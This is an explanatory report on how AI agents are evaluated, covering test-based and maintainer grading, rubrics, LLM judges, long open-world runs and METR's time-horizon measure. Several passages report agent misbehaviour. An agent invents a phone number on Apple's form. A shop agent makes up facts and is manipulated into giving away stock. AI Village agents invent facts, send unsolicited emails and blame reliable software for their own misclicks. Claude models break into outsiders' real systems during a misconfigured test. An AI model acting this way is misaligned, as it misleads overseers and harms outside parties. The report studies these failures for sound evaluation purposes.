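In August 2025, METR graded the same work in both ways. Its *Research Update* covers 18 issues from two open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. METR had already used these projects in a trial of developer productivity. The issues had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours.

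An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue in a working copy of the project. METR then ran the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed all of an issue's tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR excluded several other runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

METR also manually reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), each from a different issue. It looked for five kinds of fault, any of which made a pull request unfit to merge, and found at least one in each of the 15.

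| Fault | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the four pull requests that passed the tests still had a fault in its core function. The other kinds of fault were about as common in pull requests that passed as in those that failed, so the test result gave little information about them. Every pull request had at least three of the five kinds of fault.

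Most of these faults were fixable. METR estimated, very roughly by its own account, that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a pull request fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Since the average issue took a developer 1.3 hours, an agent that passed the tests had saved perhaps two-thirds of the work. Neither a full mark nor a zero would reflect that accurately.

None of the pull requests that passed the tests was fit to merge, but this is limited evidence because only four had passed. Even if half of all such code were fit to merge, a reviewer would reject four in a row about one time in 16. The judgements were also made by METR's own reviewers, who had not written the original solutions. The agent had a basic scaffold, and better instructions might have led it to write documentation.

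Both projects are mature, with hundreds of contributors and high standards, and many firms would accept rougher code. METR thinks such standards are somewhat unlikely to matter less once AI agents maintain the code themselves, because tests and documentation become more useful as a project grows.

### Asking the maintainers

METR (2026) followed this up by asking four maintainers, who make such decisions in practice, to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and were not told whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. The five models that wrote them ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so all are now at least a year old.

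The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The reviewers lacked the automatic checks they would normally have, and standards may have changed since the original decisions. But they judged the human changes to be 90% of the way to acceptance on average, so many rejections were probably over small matters of taste. A single accept-or-reject judgement captures more than a set of tests can, but it is noisy for borderline work.

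METR treated the 68% as the highest score anyone could expect, so a model whose work the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests.

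Some reviewers may have recognized old human changes and approved them for that reason. This would have raised the human rate and made the AI code look worse by comparison. Dividing by 68% is still more reasonable than treating every rejection as the agent's fault.

The maintainers also found differences between models with similar test results. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than the Claude models'.

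METR found few cases where tests rejected valid code. Maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one. OpenAI's audit found flawed tests much more often, but it covered only problems that its model struggled with. A flawed test also doesn't necessarily reject the solution an agent submits.

The improvement from none of 15 to about half of the code that passed doesn't measure progress between the two studies. Maintainers in the later study were told to ignore whether the agent had written tests, a requirement that all four passing pull requests in the earlier study had failed. The changes in the later study were also much smaller, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. In both studies, the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human developers normally do, so the results don't show how good the code would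 have been after a round of comments.

A majority vote is one way to reduce the noise in such judgements. The Remote Labor Index uses three evaluators per project, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects at launch. If two evaluators each accepted a random 2.5% of projects, they would agree about 95% of the time, almost always on a rejection:

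0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95

The figure therefore doesn't show that evaluators agreed on which few projects were good enough. The same level of agreement would be strong evidence of this if a model completed 41.3% of projects, because evaluators who accepted projects at random at that rate would agree only about 52% of the time.

### Rubrics and partial credit

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, so graders who disagree about whether a support system is good can still agree that it gives the right refund deadline. A rubric also shows the developer what went wrong. But it omits any quality its author didn't think of, which is why the Remote Labor Index doesn't use one.

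Rubrics also allow partial credit, which is easy to misread. Suppose a firm will accept a support system only if it meets all of 20 criteria, and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average mark is 95%, but the chance that a given system is fully acceptable is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Nearly two-thirds of the systems would need more work. The share of acceptable results also rises much faster than the average mark:

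| Average mark | Results that meet all 20 criteria |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

This may help to explain why Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects when its predecessor completed 17.9%. If each project had 20 independent requirements, raising the success rate on each requirement from about 92% to 96% would produce that increase. The projects don't have a fixed number of requirements, so this is only an illustration of how a modest improvement can more than double an all-or-nothing score.

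However, failures aren't usually independent. An agent that misunderstands the request may miss ten criteria at once. An average mark of 95% could come from 95 perfect results and five worthless ones, or from 100 results that each miss one criterion. The firm could use 95 of the results in the first case and none in the second. An average alone, such as Epoch's 65%, therefore can't show how many results are usable.

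Some benchmarks grade with a rubric but give no credit for partial success. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 questions about how large programs work, such as how a mail server behaves when a destination stops responding. At release, the top models passed 30% of these questions under the strictest threshold, which requires a perfect rubric score. This rule makes sense if every criterion is essential, but is too harsh if some are only desirable. For example, an engineer could still use an explanation that gets the cause right but omits one log message.

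### Writing a maintainer's standards down in advance

FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, separates essential criteria from desirable ones. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task deciding what they would require before merging a solution. They would refuse to merge a solution that failed any essential criterion, called a "blocker". The other criteria cover qualities such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

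Programs check whatever they can. They run the hidden tests and reject any change that touches unrelated files. They also run the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where those tests should fail. A test that passes there can't detect the fault the agent was supposed to fix. A language model checks style and design against written instructions.

One task requires a program to print every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, so an ordinary test would pass. The maintainer made this a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed where the function sends its output. That is a good reason, though another maintainer might have accepted the code and asked for the change later.

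Each task's author tests the grading by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check that the criteria accept it. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers. It also adds criteria for thoroughness, which cover what an agent should infer from a short request and the existing code. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug, and a good engineer would fix both. Leaving this requirement out of the request is fair because the agent can find the second bug by reading the code.

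The new version separates models much more clearly. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the previous version and by 28 on this one (45.5% to 17.7%). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison published in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

It would be natural to read 49.1% as the share of changes that maintainers would merge, but the score also includes the marks for desirable qualities:

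Score = share of solutions that pass every blocker × average mark of those solutions

No solution can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions must have passed every blocker. If the solutions that passed averaged 85%, they would make up about 58% of the total.

Even that share is a prediction of what maintainers would do, because no maintainer reads each solution. Lu and colleagues are confident that the maintainers would approve anything that meets their criteria. But METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had once merged, so people probably won't follow any written standard exactly. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether they agree with the blockers.

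### Choosing the better of two results

People who can't say exactly how good a design is may still know which of two designs they prefer. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators also compare two agents' versions of a project, using the freelancer's work as a guide. They decide which is closer to completion and which is better overall. Scale Labs turns these preferences into Elo ratings, which were first used in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each side will win.

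Pairwise comparison can rank agents even when a client would reject everything they produce, so a high rating doesn't mean the work is usable.

OpenAI's GDPval shows how much the choice of grader can change what a test measures. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include replying to a dissatisfied customer who wants to return something and checking purchase orders for inconsistent prices. In the original version, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. According to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored 38.8%.

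*How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that by December 2025, GPT-5.2 was beating or matching professionals 70.9% of the time. TechRadar describes the earlier figures as wins and doesn't mention ties, so the increase from 47.6% is meaningful only if those figures also include ties. A tie is good enough for an employer who wants to replace the professional's work, but not for one who hopes to improve on it.

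The results of GDPval-AA, where the grader is a language model, are Elo ratings. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,932 and Claude Opus 4.8 a rating of 1,890. Under the standard Elo formula, the 42-point difference means that the judge should prefer Claude Fable 5's work about 56% of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−42/400)) ≈ 0.56

The Decoder calls this a 2.2% improvement, but percentage changes in Elo ratings have no meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the figure to about 1.5% without changing any prediction about who wins.

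The expert version estimates how often a model's work is as good as a professional's. GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, so its ratings could be the same whether all the models did better than professionals or all did worse. Either version can help a reader choose between two models, but only the expert version gives direct evidence about whether a firm could give the work to an AI.

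### Language models as judges

An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work, can apply a rubric, make an accept-or-reject decision or compare two results. It is fast enough to regrade a whole benchmark whenever a new model appears. But its errors may consistently lean in one direction, and averaging more of its judgements won't remove that bias.

The Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index with an AI agent as the judge. The agent opened the AI's work and the freelancer's in real applications, inspected both, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center set the agent's threshold so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then used the same threshold for two newer models.

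| Model | Projects that people accepted | Projects that the AI judge accepted | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 (6.25%) | 43 (17.9%) | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 (8.33%) | 45 (18.8%) | 2.3 times |

The project counts are calculated from the percentages. With other reasonable thresholds, the overestimates were roughly threefold for GPT-5.5 and two and a half times for Claude Opus 4.8. The accurate total for the earlier models isn't evidence that the judge is accurate, because the center chose the threshold to produce that total.

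The judge ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The center concludes that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people in measuring absolute ability.

Using the judge to estimate how fast automation was advancing would have correctly shown progress but greatly overstated its speed. Between the earlier models and the two newer ones, the average acceptance rate slightly more than doubled by the human count, from 3.3% to 7.3%, but rose more than fivefold by the judge's count.

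The center attributes this to the judge having the same weaknesses as the agents it grades, which are often bad at using professional software. A judge that can't operate the software will miss faults such as the malformed 3D model behind GPT-5.5's bathroom picture. The threshold may also have been too lenient for the newer models because it was set using work that was mostly bad in obvious ways.

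This failure may not affect every LLM judge equally. A judge can check whether a warning message uses a particular function, as in FrontierCode, by reading a few lines of code, but it needs professional software and some taste to decide whether a client would accept a bathroom design. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval came fairly close to human performance, agreeing with experts about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. But a small average gap can hide a bias towards newer models, and OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

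People could correct much of the bias by regrading only the work that the judge accepts. For GPT-5.5, they would regrade 43 projects instead of 240. They would also need to check a sample of the rejected projects, because the published totals don't show how many of those were good.

METR points out that if language models can grade subjective work reliably, developers can also use those grades to train agents, which may close the gap between passing tests and producing acceptable work. But if the judge rarely opens the 3D model, training on its grades will reward agents for attractive pictures, and their scores could rise without their designs improving.

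### What grading costs

Human grading takes a lot of time in total, even when each grade is much quicker than doing the work. If one grade takes 5% of the time a human needs to do the task, 20 grades take as long as the task itself. An evaluator who uses three graders per result reaches 20 grades during the seventh attempt.

The freelance projects took a mean of 28.9 hours, so the full set of 240 represents about 6,900 hours of work. If grading a project takes 5% as long as doing it, one grader would need almost 350 hours to assess a single model. Having three graders assess every project would take more than 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work for one person.

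An evaluator can take a minute to reject a file that won't open, but may need an hour to find the flaw in a design that looks finished. As agents improve, they produce fewer broken files and more borderline results, so each result probably takes longer to grade. The cost of grading can therefore rise even if the number of models stays the same.

FrontierCode requires most of this effort in advance. If a maintainer could review one solution in 15 minutes, the 40 hours spent preparing a task would be enough for 160 reviews. Lu and colleagues run each model five times at every level of reasoning effort, so eight models with four levels each would use up all 160, and every later model would need more. Written criteria clearly take less work for a benchmark that many developers will use for a year.

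If an evaluator will run a test only a few times, the 40 hours are better spent having the maintainer judge the work directly. A person can recognize a good but unexpected solution that fixed criteria might reject. The evaluator could also spend all 40 hours on a single run and examine both the result and how the agent reached it.

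## Single long runs in real settings

Kapoor and colleagues advocate open-world evaluations, which center on a single, closely studied run. The support firm could do such an evaluation by having an agent build its system and answer live customers for two weeks, while a manager handles anything only a person can do, such as signing a software contract.

### What one run can show

One success shows that an agent can complete a task, but it is very weak evidence of how often the agent would do so. In a single run, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time may succeed, and one that succeeds 80% of the time may fail.

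Comparing two agents is no easier. If each succeeds half the time, a single run of each will produce one success and one failure half the time:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs than between agents.

A single success can still be a useful early warning, because even an unreliable ability matters if someone can keep trying. An agent with a 10% success rate will probably succeed at least once in 20 attempts:

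1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

That is good enough for a spammer, who can ignore the failures, but not for a firm whose failures are wrong refunds already paid to customers. Where evaluators can afford it, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts, or the success rate per dollar. At $1,000 a run, 20 attempts would cost $20,000, which evaluators often can't afford.

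A single run can show evaluators how an agent works, because it contains hundreds of decisions. If the agent makes up a fact when a form requires one, they learn that it sometimes does this, but not how often.

### An app taken through Apple's review

Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such evaluations regularly. Its 17 members come from universities, government, industry and non-profit groups. In the first experiment, published in 2026, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store.

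The team kept the app simple because it was less interested in programming than in the rest of the process. A developer has to sign the app with the right certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, publish a privacy policy on a web page, answer compliance questions, and deal with Apple's reviewers. Coding benchmarks leave most of this out. Apple would either publish the app or not, so the experiment had an unusually clear result for an open-world evaluation and was, by that measure, an intermediate task.

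The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that can use a browser and work for days. It had almost complete control of a virtual Mac, plus accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model use. The team then did two dry runs, which stopped before contacting Apple, and fixed several faults in the setup before the real attempt.

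The team told the agent that it was in an evaluation. Models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them, so telling the agent could have affected the result. Kapoor and colleagues argue that hiding a test from a capable model is becoming impractical, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knew about the test. They also wanted the agent to know that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

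In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times. Four of these interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability:

- OpenClaw crashed once, and someone had to restart it.
- A person had to approve the final release, to comply with Apple's policy.
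- The others involved signing in to Apple's systems, which deliberately block simulated clicks on sensitive steps such as two-factor authentication.

The fifth was the agent's own failing. It couldn't find the Apple credentials the team had given it earlier, and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent searched its files, found a different key that still worked, and carried on without signing in. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a memory lapse rather than an inability to handle credentials. That seems fair, though a ten-day task also requires the agent to keep track of such things.

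The log also showed an error that nobody noticed during the run, so nobody intervened. In the phone number field of Apple's form, the agent entered a number reserved for fictional use. It could have asked for a real one, as it had asked for help with the credentials. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that telling the agent about the evaluation may have contributed. The rules penalized unnecessary questions, which may have encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking. If so, the intervention count made the agent look more independent partly because it made up information it lacked.

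Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of the $1,000 cost. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. The team had set it to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30, which greatly increased the cost. Partway through, without prompting, the agent began giving the checks to subagents (helper agents that start without the long history of the run) and keeping shorter notes. These changes cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

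The finished app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and the agent's App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app without objections, so approval is a low bar for quality, and the experiment didn't test whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

A spammer wouldn't care much about a broken sound switch, and the setup costs are trivial for someone who plans to submit thousands of apps. The team therefore told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it. One run can support this kind of conclusion, because Apple could start preparing once it knew that agents could do this, even without an exact success rate.

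### Research questions with unpublished answers

A later CRUX experiment had a very different result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

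The design has two advantages. The answer is unpublished, so an agent can't look it up, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is much less dependable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

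One task was to find out whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate but ignores harmless changes in the data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit to run experiments on rented chips.

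The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering and ran hundreds of hours of experiments on graphics chips. But the agents tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them after poor results, and wrote papers about the failure. In the detector paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the author who reviewed it called "a huge leap".

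Both agents stopped exploring far too early. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could check the balance at any time. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to rethink the experiments.

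Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that agents can recognize bad research but can't yet produce good research. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

The people running the experiment intervened three times. They worked around a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable. The last two interventions were more generous than working around an incidental bug, because a journal or employer might count a missed deadline or unreadable paper as a failure. The agents failed even with this help, which makes the result more convincing. If the papers had been accepted, the help would have made it harder to credit the agents with the success.

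Kirgis and colleagues also checked whether the scaffold caused these faults. They gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw most of the same faults. But this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It also found a dataset with real changes in it, which the Claude agents had hardly used. The second run therefore supports the claim that these agents managed resources badly, but not the narrower claim that agents stop before spending their budgets.

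Twelve collaborators recorded their predictions before seeing any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections surprised few of them. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and that didn't happen. When there are only a few runs, almost any result can seem obvious afterwards, and recording predictions is an easy safeguard against that.

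The results contrast sharply with Claude Opus 5.5's success on TasteVal, which gives agents a definite score to improve. In the shadow evaluations, agents have to decide what would count as a worthwhile finding. That difference could explain the contrast, but Claude Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model Kirgis and colleagues tested. Repeating the shadow evaluations with Claude Opus 5.5 would help separate the two explanations.

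### Reading the logs

The explanation for the rejections comes mostly from the logs. The team's shorter account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that analysing them took more than a hundred hours. Few organizations can spend that long on every new model, and longer runs or more agents produce even more to read.

Language models can help analysts read long runs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts a whole run on one timeline. It shows recorded events, such as messages from people and the launch of subagents, alongside a language model's labels for each step. An analyst can click on a label and check it against the original text.

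Pilditch and colleagues tried it on an agent working on the detector question. This was apparently a separate trial, because it used Claude Opus 4.7. The agent launched subagents 79 times, and they generated 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. About three-quarters of the new work went into writing and reviewing the paper, while coming up with solutions took about 22,000 tokens. The labelling model classified two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses.

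This fits Kirgis and colleagues' account of agents that polished weak ideas instead of looking for better ones. But each output could have only one main label, so the labels may not capture ideas that came up during other work. To test the labels, Pilditch and colleagues had the same model classify every output five times, and all five labels matched for 82% of outputs. This measures consistency, but the study had no independent human labels for checking accuracy.

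Some checks don't depend on a model's judgement. Pilditch and colleagues searched three registries for the works each paper cited. They couldn't confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with four of the 69 in the human paper. An unconfirmed reference isn't necessarily invented, but a reviewer would have much more to check in the agent's paper.

The timeline also includes 57 messages from the human operator, mostly about permissions and access. Counting every message as an intervention would make this agent look far more dependent on people than the one that published the app, while counting only help with the research might make it look almost independent. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of autonomous research agents, sensibly records separate totals for permission requests and advice about the research.

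### From a compiler to a village

Other long runs differ greatly in how much their organizers specified.

| Project | Specified | Left open | Possible judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C compiler | A compiler that can build large existing programs | Internal design, efficiency, when to stop | Test suites and the programs themselves |
| CRUX app | A simple app in the App Store | What the app does and how to satisfy Apple | Apple's reviewers |
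| Office shop | Running a small shop | Stock, prices, how to treat customers | The accounts, though with no agreed end |
| AI Village | An aim, such as raising money for charity | Nearly everything else | Nobody in particular |

Carlini's $20,000 compiler project had the clearest goal. Over two weeks, his Claude agents produced a compiler that could build the Linux kernel and the game Doom. Kapoor and colleagues report that it passed 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, a standard C compiler. But the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Once the compiler reached about 100,000 lines of code, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

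Some people saw months of expert work done in days, while others saw a compiler that no professional would release. One user reported that the compiler couldn't compile "Hello world", the traditional first program, without extra setup. Both reactions were reasonable, because no one had specified whether the project was a test of long stretches of productive work or of the quality of the finished software. The project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for long stretches when they have good tests to work against.

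In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small automated shop in Anthropic's office, a forerunner of Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. The agent managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and more locations, the shop made a profit each week. The improvement may have come from better models, but the setup and the customers also changed, so comparing the two phases doesn't measure how much the models improved.

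The agent's failures are more informative than its financial results. During the second phase, *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated it into giving away its stock. A few profitable weeks with friendly customers would not have revealed this weakness. One successful manipulation is enough to show that a shop needs a safeguard, but not how often ordinary customers would try the same thing.

AI Village is closer still to open-ended goals. The non-profit AI Digest gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat, then sets them goals such as organizing an event or finding subscribers for a newsletter. The project has run since April 2025, long enough to show that its agents have often invented facts and become stuck in unproductive loops across many different goals, though agents from late 2025 did noticeably better.

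In AI Digest's AI Village, one of the agents' goals was to design a test of open-ended goal pursuit and then take it. *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* describes the run in a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The agents, which ran on mid-2025 models, spent about ten days writing rules, scoring schemes and task descriptions before a person told them to start doing things. Three of them independently produced nearly the same framework during that time.

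Claude Opus 4 completed 50 of the tasks, taking about 25 minutes on each. Another agent, o3, spent roughly two weeks trying and failing to restore one deleted row in a spreadsheet. Gemini repeatedly misclicked and reported the results as serious bugs in Gmail and Google Docs.

The 50 completed tasks are nearly meaningless as a score because the agents wrote the tasks, attempted them and decided when they were done. An agent could do well by setting itself easy work. An outside judge with a fixed standard would have made at least some of them intermediate tasks. The agents' behaviour in the log is better evidence. They preferred writing documents about a job to doing it, and they blamed reliable software for their own mistakes.

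### Objections and replies

Kapoor and colleagues concede many of the objections to this method. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, because websites change and solutions that a later agent could find accumulate online. An agent that publishes an app next year may be more capable, or it may have read about this run. The researchers accept this limitation in exchange for a realistic setting. Publishing the logs lets other people check the evaluators' account of a run even though they can't repeat it.

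Human help also makes it unclear who deserves the credit. A detailed record of the help reduces the problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as incidental. Kapoor and colleagues treated the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault and acknowledged that this was a judgement call. A company planning to use OpenClaw would have good reason to count the crash as a failure of the system, even though the model didn't cause it.

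Experimenters usually report on themselves, which is the hardest objection to answer. Anthropic's employees described what their company's model had achieved with the compiler, and OpenAI published a similar account of a 25-hour run by its own coding agent, with no independent assessment. Independent researchers have biases too. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they concluded from their experiment that agents can't yet do open-ended research. The people who graded the papers were co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written them.

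They respond mainly by being open. They published the reviews, survey answers and much of the underlying material, but withheld the detailed logs for the detector question because the human paper was still unpublished. They also included collaborators with different expectations and reported their disagreements, for example over whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early idea. For future studies, they want "adversarial collaborators", people who expect a different result and help design the test. This would improve the studies more than publishing more logs, since few outsiders will spend a hundred hours reading them.

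Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for anyone who runs an open-world evaluation:

1. State which ability the run is meant to measure and what a success would imply.
2. Allow help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how people gave it.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent that flags anything unusual.
5. Do dry runs first.
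6. Report the cost alongside the result.

Almost every earlier open-world evaluation in the survey lacked at least one of a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of cost. Stating what is measured is the easiest of these to do, and would have prevented much of the argument about the compiler. Reporting cost matters because an agent that fails on a small budget may only have needed a larger one. That explanation is much less plausible for the shadow evaluations, where the Claude agents left most of their money unspent.

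### When the test reaches other people

An agent that works with real services can also affect people who never agreed to take part. AI Village's agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In one of the research runs, an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. The CRUX team kept the app-building agent on a virtual machine, checked on it once a day and required approval before release. These precautions didn't catch the invented phone number before it reached Apple. The main argument for monitoring during the run is that a daily check can't stop an action that takes a second.

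Evaluators can also connect agents to real systems by accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes tests in which Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In four incidents, the models broke into outsiders' real systems. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

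Unlike the CRUX team, the people running those tests had not planned for contact with outsiders, because the tests were supposed to be closed. Evaluators can reduce the danger by blocking network access with controls the agent cannot change and checking the block before each run. They can also instruct the agent to stop and ask if a supposedly simulated system appears to be real. Tests that penalize questions should exempt these, because a penalty would discourage the agent from following that instruction.

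## Measuring progress when tasks differ in more than length

An agent that writes a compiler or publishes an app shows that it can do that job, but a list of such jobs doesn't show how fast agents are improving. To compare agents from different years, evaluators need a scale that runs from one-minute lookups to week-long projects. The best-known is METR's time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It summarizes hundreds of results in one number that is easy to picture. The number is more meaningful if a task's length determines most of its difficulty.

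### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

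METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. It hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and paid bonuses for success and speed. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2.

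METR then runs the agent on every task, currently six times each, and counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

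Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β controls how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's results. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. On the curve, its chance of success is 77% on a 30-minute task and 23% on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This slope is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

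METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the work several times faster than people. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

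### Why the suite ran out

In early 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows four of the recalculated horizons and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee reports.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (original version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
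| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 13 times the lower one. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails, and the suite has few tasks that the strongest models usually fail. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more. If an agent completes nearly all of those, its horizon is probably well above eight hours, but the results can't show whether it is 20 hours or 100. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

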